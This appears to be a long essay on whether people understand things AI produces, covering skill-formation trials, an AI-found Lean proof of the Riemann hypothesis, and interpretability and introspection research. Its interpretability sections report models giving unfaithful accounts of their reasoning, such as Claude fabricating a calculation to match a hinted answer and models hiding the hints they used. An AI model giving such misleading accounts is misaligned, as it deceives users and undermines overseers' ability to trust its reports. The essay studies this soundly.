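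Students with the agent finished faster and with fewer faults, but knew much less about their own program. They were worse at recognising which pieces of code were in it and what each piece was for. When both groups had to add features using only the chatbot, the agent group did slightly better, but only because they started from a more complete game. After the researchers adjusted for this, the agent group did worse. Students who knew little about web programming produced code as good as the experts' when they had the agent, so their work no longer showed what they could do alone.

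### Lawyers who kept what they gained

A University of Minnesota study of law students had the opposite result. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, students who used AI to summarise legal materials did better than students who hadn't when they later had to apply the rules without it. The researchers had expected the AI users to struggle. Minnesota Law Magazine's *Research Insights* (2026) cautions that the tasks were more structured than much real legal work.

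This result can be reconciled with those of the other trials. The AI summarised the rules, but the students still had to apply them, and the later task tested how well they could do that. They also already had legal training, so a good summary could help them much as a good textbook would. In the fractions experiment, by contrast, the AI did the task that people later had to do alone.

Experience also seems to affect what people learn from AI. The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026) summarises a three-month trial by David Autor and colleagues with 133 patent lawyers at 11 firms. AI improved the quality of the lawyers' work while they had it. In a later task without it, senior lawyers who had used AI outperformed those who hadn't by 0.45 standard deviations, a fairly large difference. Junior lawyers who had used AI were no better on average than those who hadn't, but Yao (2026), in *When the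 Scaffold Stays On*, reports that more of them did either well or badly. Autor and colleagues take this as a sign that AI helped some juniors learn faster and did for others the tasks they would have learned from. A senior lawyer can compare an AI's draft with how she would have written it, which a beginner can't yet do.

Yao's own research follows 10,419 people on Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. He couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, users with stronger signs of AI use improved slightly less in the site's contests. He found no clear shortfall in improvement among those who had also qualified for elite competitions that ban AI. Among recent entrants to one of these competitions, those whose signs of AI use had increased more tended to be in higher-scoring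 teams. Yao suggests that the competitions select people who use AI to practise more effectively rather than to avoid practising. But people also solve more problems at the first attempt when they get better at programming, so the signs may partly reflect skill.

Most of the trials lasted between a few minutes and a few months. Fan (2026) argues in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that nobody can yet tell whether AI is eroding skills across whole populations, because companies record how people use AI but don't measure what they can do without it. Fan proposes linking these records, with users' consent, to tests taken without AI, while randomly varying whether the AI gives answers, hints or feedback. Of the trials described here, only the one in Turkey randomly assigned people to an AI that gave answers or one that gave hints.

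## Case reports of mathematical proofs found by AI

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The proof is correct, so mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but hardly any of them can say why. This is probably the clearest case so far of knowing that something is true before understanding why.

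The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that, under the hypothesis, all the points where this function equals zero, apart from some "trivial" ones, lie on a single line. This gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from what mathematicians expect. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) notes that mathematicians had already worked out, in hundreds of papers and books, what would follow if the hypothesis were true. A mathematician can use those results knowing only that the hypothesis is true, without understanding the proof.

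### What a computer can check

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is a much shorter example. If you multiply together all the primes in any finite list and add 1, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so none of the result's prime factors are on the list. Readers fill in small steps themselves, such as the fact that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) shows part of a proof of the same theorem in Lean, a programming language for mathematics that first appeared in 2013. Lean code, by contrast, has to supply every step, down to the axioms and the rules of logic, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step obeys the rules. Checking takes no insight, so a computer can do it as reliably for millions of steps as for ten. *Verification files for the Lean proof of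 the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

The kernel could contain a bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of such bugs in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Mathematicians therefore also use independently written checkers, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof come with a mathematical proof that they can't accept a false proof.

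The code might also prove something other than what its author meant. Kevin Buzzard, who runs the blog Xena, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A two-line version in Lean looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of that version, but it can't detect that the statement isn't Fermat's. People have to check that, and for some theorems it means reading thousands of lines of definitions.

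For the Riemann hypothesis this was easy, because experts had already written and vetted the statement for Mathlib, Lean's main library. According to the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code within a day, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. In the notice, the community certifies the proof as correct and says it looks forward to work that will help explain the proof's new ideas.

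### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, with a four-page note and no paper. He first said that a written version would be over 250,000 pages long. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that this was a joke and that the real figure was 60,000. Alpöge added that he couldn't produce anything readable and that most of the proof was probably unnecessary. He had guided the work, but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

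The physicists Collins studied could visit someone who had built a working laser, but mathematicians puzzled by this proof had no such person to visit, since even Alpöge could not keep up towards the end. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) says that nobody has read all the code, and quotes Buzzard's remark to The Register: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Mathematicians could ask an AI, though, and several did. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, had a 164-page guide ready the day after the announcement and a 265-page version the day after that, both written with Claude and two other AI systems. The guide, which he links to in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), has three main parts:

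1. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, called (M), and two more technical estimates. (M) puts an upper limit on a certain sum over powers of primes.
2. It proves the two estimates from published theorems.
3. It reduces (M) to thirteen further hypotheses and proves none of them outright.

A reader of the guide can learn that the Riemann hypothesis is true because (M) is true, much as Campbell's son learned that his house burned down because of the wiring. She understands more than the boy does, because she can follow the argument from (M) to the hypothesis. But if someone asks her why (M) is true, she may only be able to say that a computer has checked it.

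### Whether the shorter version helped

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same theorems. It came in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. Rubinstein ran the compact edition through six checkers, and all accepted it.

The readable edition is four times as long as the compact one, which would itself fill about 1,500 pages at 50 lines a page. A shorter proof is less to read, but it may leave out material that would help the reader follow it.

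Still, the rewriting seems to have helped people trying to explain the proof. Rubinstein followed his long guide with a 45-page outline of the shortened version. McBurnett also lists an interactive map of the proof by Bartosz Naskręcki and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University that specifies exactly which steps are taken on trust. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Buzzard's remark appeared on 24 November, before any of this except Rubinstein's first guide, so it may already be a little out of date.

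Adriazola directed Claude in drafting his account, and Rubinstein directed AI systems in writing his long guide, so the documents don't show how much either man understands. They may not be good explanations either. The mathematician Terence Tao calls AI's record at exposition "decidedly mixed", because it tends to dwell on trivial points and say too little about the interesting ones.

Within ten days of the announcement, Axiom had extended the method to a related hypothesis about families of number systems, though the result still depends on three published theorems. Axiom builds AI systems that prove theorems, so its result may not show that any person understood the original proof. Such an extension would once have been good evidence that someone did, because adapting a reason to a new case is one of the abilities on Hills's list.

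### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had a similar experience in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand arrangements of countries and used a computer to check them all. Many mathematicians were unhappy with this. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, William Thurston thought that they mostly didn't doubt the result, but wanted to understand it as well as know that it was true. He believed that the purpose of mathematics is to advance human understanding, and that proving theorems is only one way of doing that.

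Hales (2026) puts reliability before understanding. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, he says that what matters to him is that mathematics is consistent and reliable enough to support science and civilisation. His best-known proof, of the Kepler conjecture about stacking spheres, relied on long computer calculations. By his standard, a proof in Lean that nobody has read is better than a readable one that might contain a mistake.

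The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede take a view closer to Thurston's in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They point out that a proof normally gives mathematicians a reason to believe a result without taking anyone's word for it, because they can in principle work through the proof themselves. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can rerun the checks on Alpöge's proof, but they would then be like Grimm's pupil, who believes the answer to a sum because a calculator gave it.

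De Toffoli and Duede want "proof" to mean something that people can share and learn from. They are right that this is missing, but their definition could suggest that the Riemann hypothesis is still in doubt, which it isn't. A readable argument can also fail. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician released a 940-page attempt by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. About ninety people used coding agents to help translate it into Lean. They found 293 false statements and showed that the argument relied on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

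### Understanding that comes later

It may be too early to complain. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao argued that mathematicians should put less emphasis on finding proofs and more on what he calls "proof digestion". He thinks the most valuable part of this is giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". The prime number theorem, which gives the approximate number of primes up to a given size, is one good precedent. It was first proved in 1896, and Donald Newman found a proof only a few pages long in 1980.

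AI proofs can become clear much faster than that. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. It states that the zeros lie at least a fixed distance from a certain line, but not exactly where they are. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), experts had worked out the proof's argument within two weeks. The proof uses hidden connections between old concepts, although mathematicians had long expected it to need new ones. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

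Dunn was about as well prepared as a reader could be, since he had helped develop some of the proof's techniques. Quanta Magazine also presents the case as an exception among recent AI proofs. The four-colour theorem shows that a clear explanation may take decades to come, if it comes at all. In 1997 Neil Robertson and three colleagues published a simpler proof, but a computer still had to check 633 arrangements.

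Nobody yet knows which of these the Riemann proof will resemble. Sernau's team cut its length by more than 99% in five days, which is hopeful because it means most of the original wasn't needed. But Williams, writing just before that, thought the proof too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contained ideas useful elsewhere.

The Riemann hypothesis also gets far more attention than other theorems. OpenAI's release in October contained 722 papers, by Buzzard's count on Xena, and few of them will draw a large audience. If experts must spend weeks on a proof before anyone understands it, many of these results may remain known but not understood.

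### How to tell who understands a proof

Mathematicians have mostly earned their reputations by being the first to prove things. In an essay that McBurnett also quotes, Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT expect AI to end that (Etingof also consults part-time for Anthropic). They compare proofs to gold in a city that uses gold as money. If strangers arrive who can make gold, it eventually stops working as money. They want mathematicians to get recognition for explaining, teaching and drawing results together instead.

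Tao likewise warns that institutions such as journals and prizes were built for a time when proofs were scarce. But if explaining a proof is to earn the credit that finding one used to, people will need a way to tell whether the person explaining it understands it.

A fluent explanation isn't enough to show understanding. Burnyeat's pupil could have recited the proof of his theorem to an audience, and an AI can write a much more fluent explanation than he could.

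Questions that the speaker hasn't prepared for are a better test. Suppose someone has just recited Euclid's proof. Here are two things a listener could ask her:

- **Is the product of the primes plus 1 always prime itself?** It isn't. 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 is 30,031, which is 59 × 509. The proof needs only a prime that is missing from the list, and 59 and 509 both are.
- **Would the proof still work if you subtracted 1 instead of adding it?** It would, as long as the result is greater than 1. It fails if 2 is the only prime on the list.

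Someone who had only memorised the proof would probably get stuck on at least one of these questions. They test the kind of ability on Hills's list, as the lamp cord did for Campbell's son. But a speaker can get an AI to suggest likely questions and learn the answers, so the listener would need to ask several, including some unusual ones, and would have to understand the proof well enough to think of them. Even a speaker who understands her work well may freeze when people question her.

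Asking authors to explain their proofs could be useful even if nobody can tell who is reading from a script. People rated their understanding of how a zip works lower after trying to explain it. An author planning a talk may likewise find a step she can't explain while she still has time to work it out.

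## Studies of whether people can understand how AI systems work

Mathematicians may come to understand a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without understanding the AI that helped to find it. People who want to understand an AI system may want any of three things. Suppose a doctor uses a program that estimates from photographs whether moles are cancerous. She might want to predict its estimate for the next photograph, to understand why it classified this mole as cancerous, or only to use the program to understand skin cancer. After years of using it, she might predict its estimates well without knowing which features they depend on, and the engineer who built it might know how it works but nothing about moles.

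### Skill stored as numbers

Programs like this are usually neural networks, which consist of layers of small units. Each unit does some arithmetic on the numbers it gets from the layer before:

output = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

Here the *x*s are the incoming numbers, the *w*s are weights, *b* is a constant and *f* is a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero and leaves other totals unchanged. If the incoming numbers are 0.5 and 0.2, both weights are 0.6 and *b* is zero, the unit passes on 0.42.

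A computer sets the weights, rather than a person. They start as random numbers, and during training the computer compares the network's answer to each example with the right one, works out how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts them all slightly. The network's makers choose the examples, the number of layers and the rule for adjusting the weights. They can know how to build a network that recognises melanoma without knowing how to recognise it themselves or how the network does it.

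People can look up every weight in a network after training, but this doesn't help much. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) points out that nobody can say what the number 0.42 means at neuron 456. The articles about the TEA laser failed readers because they left things out, whereas people can't interpret a network's weights even though the weights are a complete record of what it learned.

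### Learning about the world from a network nobody understands

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that a network can help us understand a subject even if we don't know in detail how the network works. She compares networks with Thomas Schelling's much simpler model of segregation, which uses two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated, although no coin needs more than 30% of its neighbours to match it.

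This shows how mild preferences *could* divide a city, and you can see that without knowing whether Schelling used real coins or a computer. To understand why an actual city is segregated, you also need evidence that people there move for this reason and not, for example, because of institutional racism. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty". She thinks it is the main thing that stops us learning from networks, and she compares three that are about equally opaque:

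| Network | What it does | Evidence linking it to its subject |
|---|---|---|
| Mole classifier | Distinguishes melanomas from healthy moles in photographs | Strong: doctors already know that a mole's appearance is a guide to cancer |
| Deep Patient | Predicts 78 medical problems from patients' records | Mixed: its predictions may partly reflect which tests doctors chose to order |
| Face classifier | Guesses from dating-site photographs whether someone is gay or straight | Weak: it picks up grooming and the way people pose |

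Deep Patient learned from the records of about 700,000 people and predicted illness more accurately than competing models. One of its developers admitted that "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". Given five photographs of each person, the face classifier identified which of two men was gay 91% of the time, and which of two women 83% of the time. Its developers took this accuracy as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. Sullivan objects that these hormones don't explain how people groom themselves or pose for a dating site.

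Jensen (2025) notes in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* that her view has become common. One objection is that people may have to look inside a program to find out whether the link is sound. Rich Caruana and colleagues describe a project from the 1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One program, whose rules people could read, had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A neural network made better predictions, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because they couldn't tell whether it had learned something equally dangerous.

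Sullivan could rightly call this a case of link uncertainty, but the researchers discovered it by understanding the program, so questions about the link and the program are hard to separate. She accepts that we need to know roughly what a network responds to, and in later work she says that the general features it relies on matter more than its inner details. One way to find these features is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the answer. If the map for a wolf detector highlights the snow, the detector is probably relying on the background instead of the animal. But each map covers only one picture, and when Julius Adebayo and colleagues scrambled a network's weights in a 2018 study, some popular methods still produced much the same map.

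Sullivan also considers the objection that the explanation comes entirely from the supporting evidence. If dermatologists discover why a ragged edge goes with cancer, the doctor seems to get her understanding from them. Sullivan replies that the network may still help the doctor explain a patient's risk, and that even if the doctor eventually discards it, she never needed to know how it works inside. Sullivan seems right that the doctor doesn't need to know the individual weights. But a doctor who knows only that the network is accurate and that appearance matters is not much better off than Campbell's son.

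### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Understanding why a network gave a particular answer is the aim of interpretability, which is research that tries to work out what computations inside an AI model produce its behaviour. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A single unit in such a model usually responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers, who worked at Anthropic, took an indirect route:

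1. They trained a second network to imitate part of the first, using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at once, and many of them match something a person would recognise, such as Texas.
2. For a particular question, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later ones and to the answer. They drew this as a graph, removed the minor connections and grouped similar features by hand.
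3. They went back to the original model, strengthened or suppressed some of these features, and checked whether its answer changed as the graph predicted.

The third step matters because the graph describes the imitation, which might reach the same answer as the model in a different way. For example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph suggested that the model goes from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This would be hard to explain if the model had simply memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

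They also asked the model to add 36 and 59. It used two routes at once. One estimated the total at about 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the total ends in 5. Together these gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the model's answer to 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 but kept the rough size of the total. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 changed the answer to 91, though by the same reasoning it should have been 92. The account is therefore largely right but incomplete.

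The model also uses its 6-and-9 features when nobody has asked for a sum. To complete a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it has to add 36 to 1959 to get the year. When the researchers swapped these features for the ones that add 9 and 9, the year changed from 1995 to 1998. They had found something that works across cases and could use it to predict what would happen in a new one.

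They then asked the model how it had reached 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced the model in this longer conversation, they found the same two routes and no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusted the model's weights until its answers came out right, whereas its explanations imitate what people write about sums.

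Like the ball players who think they never take their eyes off the ball, the model can do something and misdescribe how. Its reply is a false account of how it added 36 and 59, but a child who wanted to know why they make 95 could still learn a lot from it, because it explains the sum well.

Addition was one of the successes. The method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the questions the team tried, and even in those cases it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. An experienced person needed an hour or two to make sense of each graph.

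Part of the problem is that the second network doesn't imitate the first perfectly. The method also took as given which earlier words the model drew on at each point, so it didn't explain how the model selected them. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, for example, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because that letter was beside 1945, but not how the model had picked out 1945. Anthropic researchers have since extended the method to explain some of this selection, but many questions remain open.

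### What a model's account of itself is worth

Asking the model how it works would be much quicker, if its answers were reliable. When Tom says that he tested Ruth's battery, she can believe him, since people usually remember what they have just done. A model's account of its own workings needs more support. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) requires the account to match what the model does and to be caused by what it describes.

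A model's description of itself can be accurate without being based on self-examination. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that says it is a transformer, the usual design for language models, because its developers trained it to say so.

In some tests, models' accounts of their reasoning have omitted what influenced their answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a question. The models used the hints, but the hints appeared in only a minority of their written reasoning. People can also omit what influenced them. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers who chose from a row of identical stockings tended to pick the pair on the right, and then praised its quality.

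An experiment discussed in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) had more encouraging results. Researchers trained two models to make choices according to random priorities, so that a model choosing between flats might give one feature a lot of weight and another almost none. In a separate conversation, they asked each model how heavily it had weighted each feature. The models' reports correlated with their real priorities at 0.54 and 0.50, where 1 would be a perfect match. For models without this training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people like in a flat wasn't enough to produce accurate reports.

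The trained models couldn't have worked out their priorities by rereading their choices, because those choices were in another conversation. But the training may also have taught them a fact about themselves, such as that they care about light, which they could recall and report without observing how they decide.

*Introspective Coupling* (2026) offers some evidence that models' explanations of themselves can follow their current behaviour. It trained models on a fixed set of explanations of their own behaviour. Their behaviour drifted during training, and their explanations came to fit the new behaviour better than the training explanations did. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, a model learning to make a certain kind of decision also became much better at describing its decisions, without being trained to describe them. Its score for accurate description rose to 0.83, while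 its score on the decisions reached 0.92.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness* tests more directly whether a model's reports about its internal states are caused by those states. It adds a pattern representing a concept to the model's internal activity, then asks the model whether it notices anything unusual. Models sometimes named the concept before writing anything from which they could have inferred it, but the best models did so only about a fifth of the time.

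*Agentic Large Language Models* describes the evidence that models can report accurately on themselves as mixed. A model can learn to predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the same behaviour. But when researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models'. Given these results, the reductionists seem right that a hearer needs positive reasons to believe a speaker, but a model's account of itself is still useful for suggesting what to test.

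A model that succeeds at a task may still explain its choices incorrectly. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models do two technical tasks and explain their choices. When they chose settings for a compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the machine, their choices worked 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were right. When they chose settings for training another AI model, their explanations were right 30 percentage points more often than their choices worked.

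Chacón Sartori compares this with Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that. In the first job the models often did the right thing for the wrong reason, and in the second they often diagnosed a problem they couldn't fix. The 61-point difference between the jobs has a 95% confidence interval of 33 to 91 points, so its size is very uncertain. The jobs also differ in many ways, any of which could explain the reversal. But the explanations sounded equally sensible whether they were right or wrong, so a user couldn't have told which were right by reading them.

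### Predicting the next answer

A better way to judge an explanation is to see what people can do with it. Researchers show people how a system handled several cases, with explanations, and then ask them to predict what it will do in new cases. People could answer questions about the old cases from memory, but the new cases test whether they understand, as the lamp cord did for Campbell's son.

If the mole classifier is right 95% of the time, a good dermatologist can predict most of its answers by diagnosing the moles herself, even if she doesn't understand how it works. So for a fair test, researchers need to include plenty of cases the system gets wrong and compare people's predictions with and without the explanations.

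In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested whether explanations help people predict what a program will do. They collected more than 2,100 predictions from 32 students about two kinds of program, one that judged whether film reviews were favourable and one that worked from tables of data about people. They tried five types of explanation. Listing the details that counted most towards an answer helped students predict the answers of the program that used tables. Comparing each case with similar ones helped them predict how an answer would change if the case changed slightly. The study found no clear evidence that the other three types helped. The students also rated the explanations, but their ratings didn't indicate which ones had helped them.

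In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported experiments in which 3,800 people used programs that estimated the prices of New York flats from either two or eight facts. Some participants could see how the program calculated its estimate. Those who saw the workings of the two-fact program predicted its estimates best. But people who could see a program's workings were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much to look at.

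These programs were far simpler than a language model. In 2023 Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the same idea to explanations that language models write. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, its explanation has misled the reader, even though its answer about eagles was right. The researchers found that the models' explanations often led to wrong predictions, and that plausible explanations were no more reliable than implausible ones.

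Lindsey and colleagues tested their own explanations in this way. They gave Claude a problem involving the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't work out, and told it that someone had got the answer 4 by hand. Claude wrote out what looked like a calculation. The graph showed that it had started from 4 and worked backwards to find a cosine that would fit. If so, a different hint should produce a different answer, and it consistently did. In a similar problem with an easy square root, the graph showed real calculation, and changing the hint didn't change the final answer.

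The people who did the tracing also made these predictions, so the test supports their explanation but doesn't show how well anyone else would understand it. A correct prediction also doesn't always require understanding. Ruth might predict that her car won't start on a cold morning because it never has before, without knowing that cold weakens the battery. Changing the hint is a harder test than asking another ordinary question, because someone who had only watched Claude answer ordinary questions would have no reason to expect its answer to change.

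### How far understanding could go

By late 2026, researchers could trace how models reached some individual answers and had found a few mechanisms that a model uses for many tasks. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) reviews this work. One of its examples is Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model that uses the same 28 units for many kinds of addition. To work out which month comes eight months after June, the model adds 8 and 6, gets 14, and converts that to February. Anyone who knows this can make a good guess at how the model will handle days of the week.

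Other findings make AI systems look harder to understand. Researchers searched GPT-2, an older model, for the smallest set of connections that would let it do a certain task. They ran the search twenty times, discouraging the reuse of connections. They found several sets that were each enough for the task but had little in common, and no single connection was indispensable. In other experiments, when researchers switched off one part of a model, another part took over its work.

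Queloz and Beckmann compare such a model to a jury whose members change every day. Each new panel reads the notes that earlier panels left and adds its own, some good and some mistaken, until the last panel has to give a single verdict. There may be no single reason for the verdict, but a person could still understand a good deal about how the jury reached it.

Much of this detailed work was done on models smaller or older than the best ones now in use. Lindsey and colleagues say their most consistent finding was how complex the model is, even when it answers simple questions. In December 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and towards narrower problems on which it could measure progress.

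Demichelis thinks it is hopeless to try to explain AI systems completely. He recalls a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which cartographers make a map the same size as the empire, and later generations find it useless. An explanation has to leave things out to be useful. But this is true of explaining anything, so the story gives no special reason to give up on understanding AI.

A more specific worry is that people lack the concepts they would need to understand AI systems. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue that models' concepts differ from people's, so human words describe them badly. They propose inventing words for concepts that people want to teach models and for concepts that people could learn from models. As a first step, they trained a model to recognise one new word that controls the length of its answers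 and another that makes them more varied.

Both words name things people already understood, and being able to use a word to get longer answers is closer to knowing how to operate the model than to understanding it. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves may be a better example of people learning concepts from a machine, and they did it without words. Still, lacking a word needn't be a permanent obstacle, since someone can explain it, as Carlo did when Robin didn't know what an allophone was.

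Later in 2025, Kim and another group of colleagues suggested that models could do some of the explaining themselves. A model could find out in conversation what a person already knows, choose explanations to suit her, and check whether she has followed. This fits Grimm's account of telling, in which a good teacher prepares the hearer. But a teacher also has to be right about the subject, and Claude would have wrongly taught a pupil that it carries the 1. Kim and her colleagues accept that their approach suits cooperative models and is less suitable when the stakes are high and a model might be deceptive. It would be safer if someone could check the model's explanations by tracing or by experiment.

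Whether partial understanding is enough depends on what a person needs it for. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) makes this point about technology in general, with the example that a materials scientist and a community representative can each understand a new technology well enough for their own responsibilities without knowing the same things. The doctor with the mole classifier may need to know only that it responds to the mole and not to the ruler beside it in the photograph. An engineer who wants to correct the classifier's mistakes needs to know more about which features it combines.

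Someone who has to certify that a powerful model is safe must also know that the explanation leaves out nothing important. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily overlook a dangerous process, so failing to find one would be only slight evidence that none exists.
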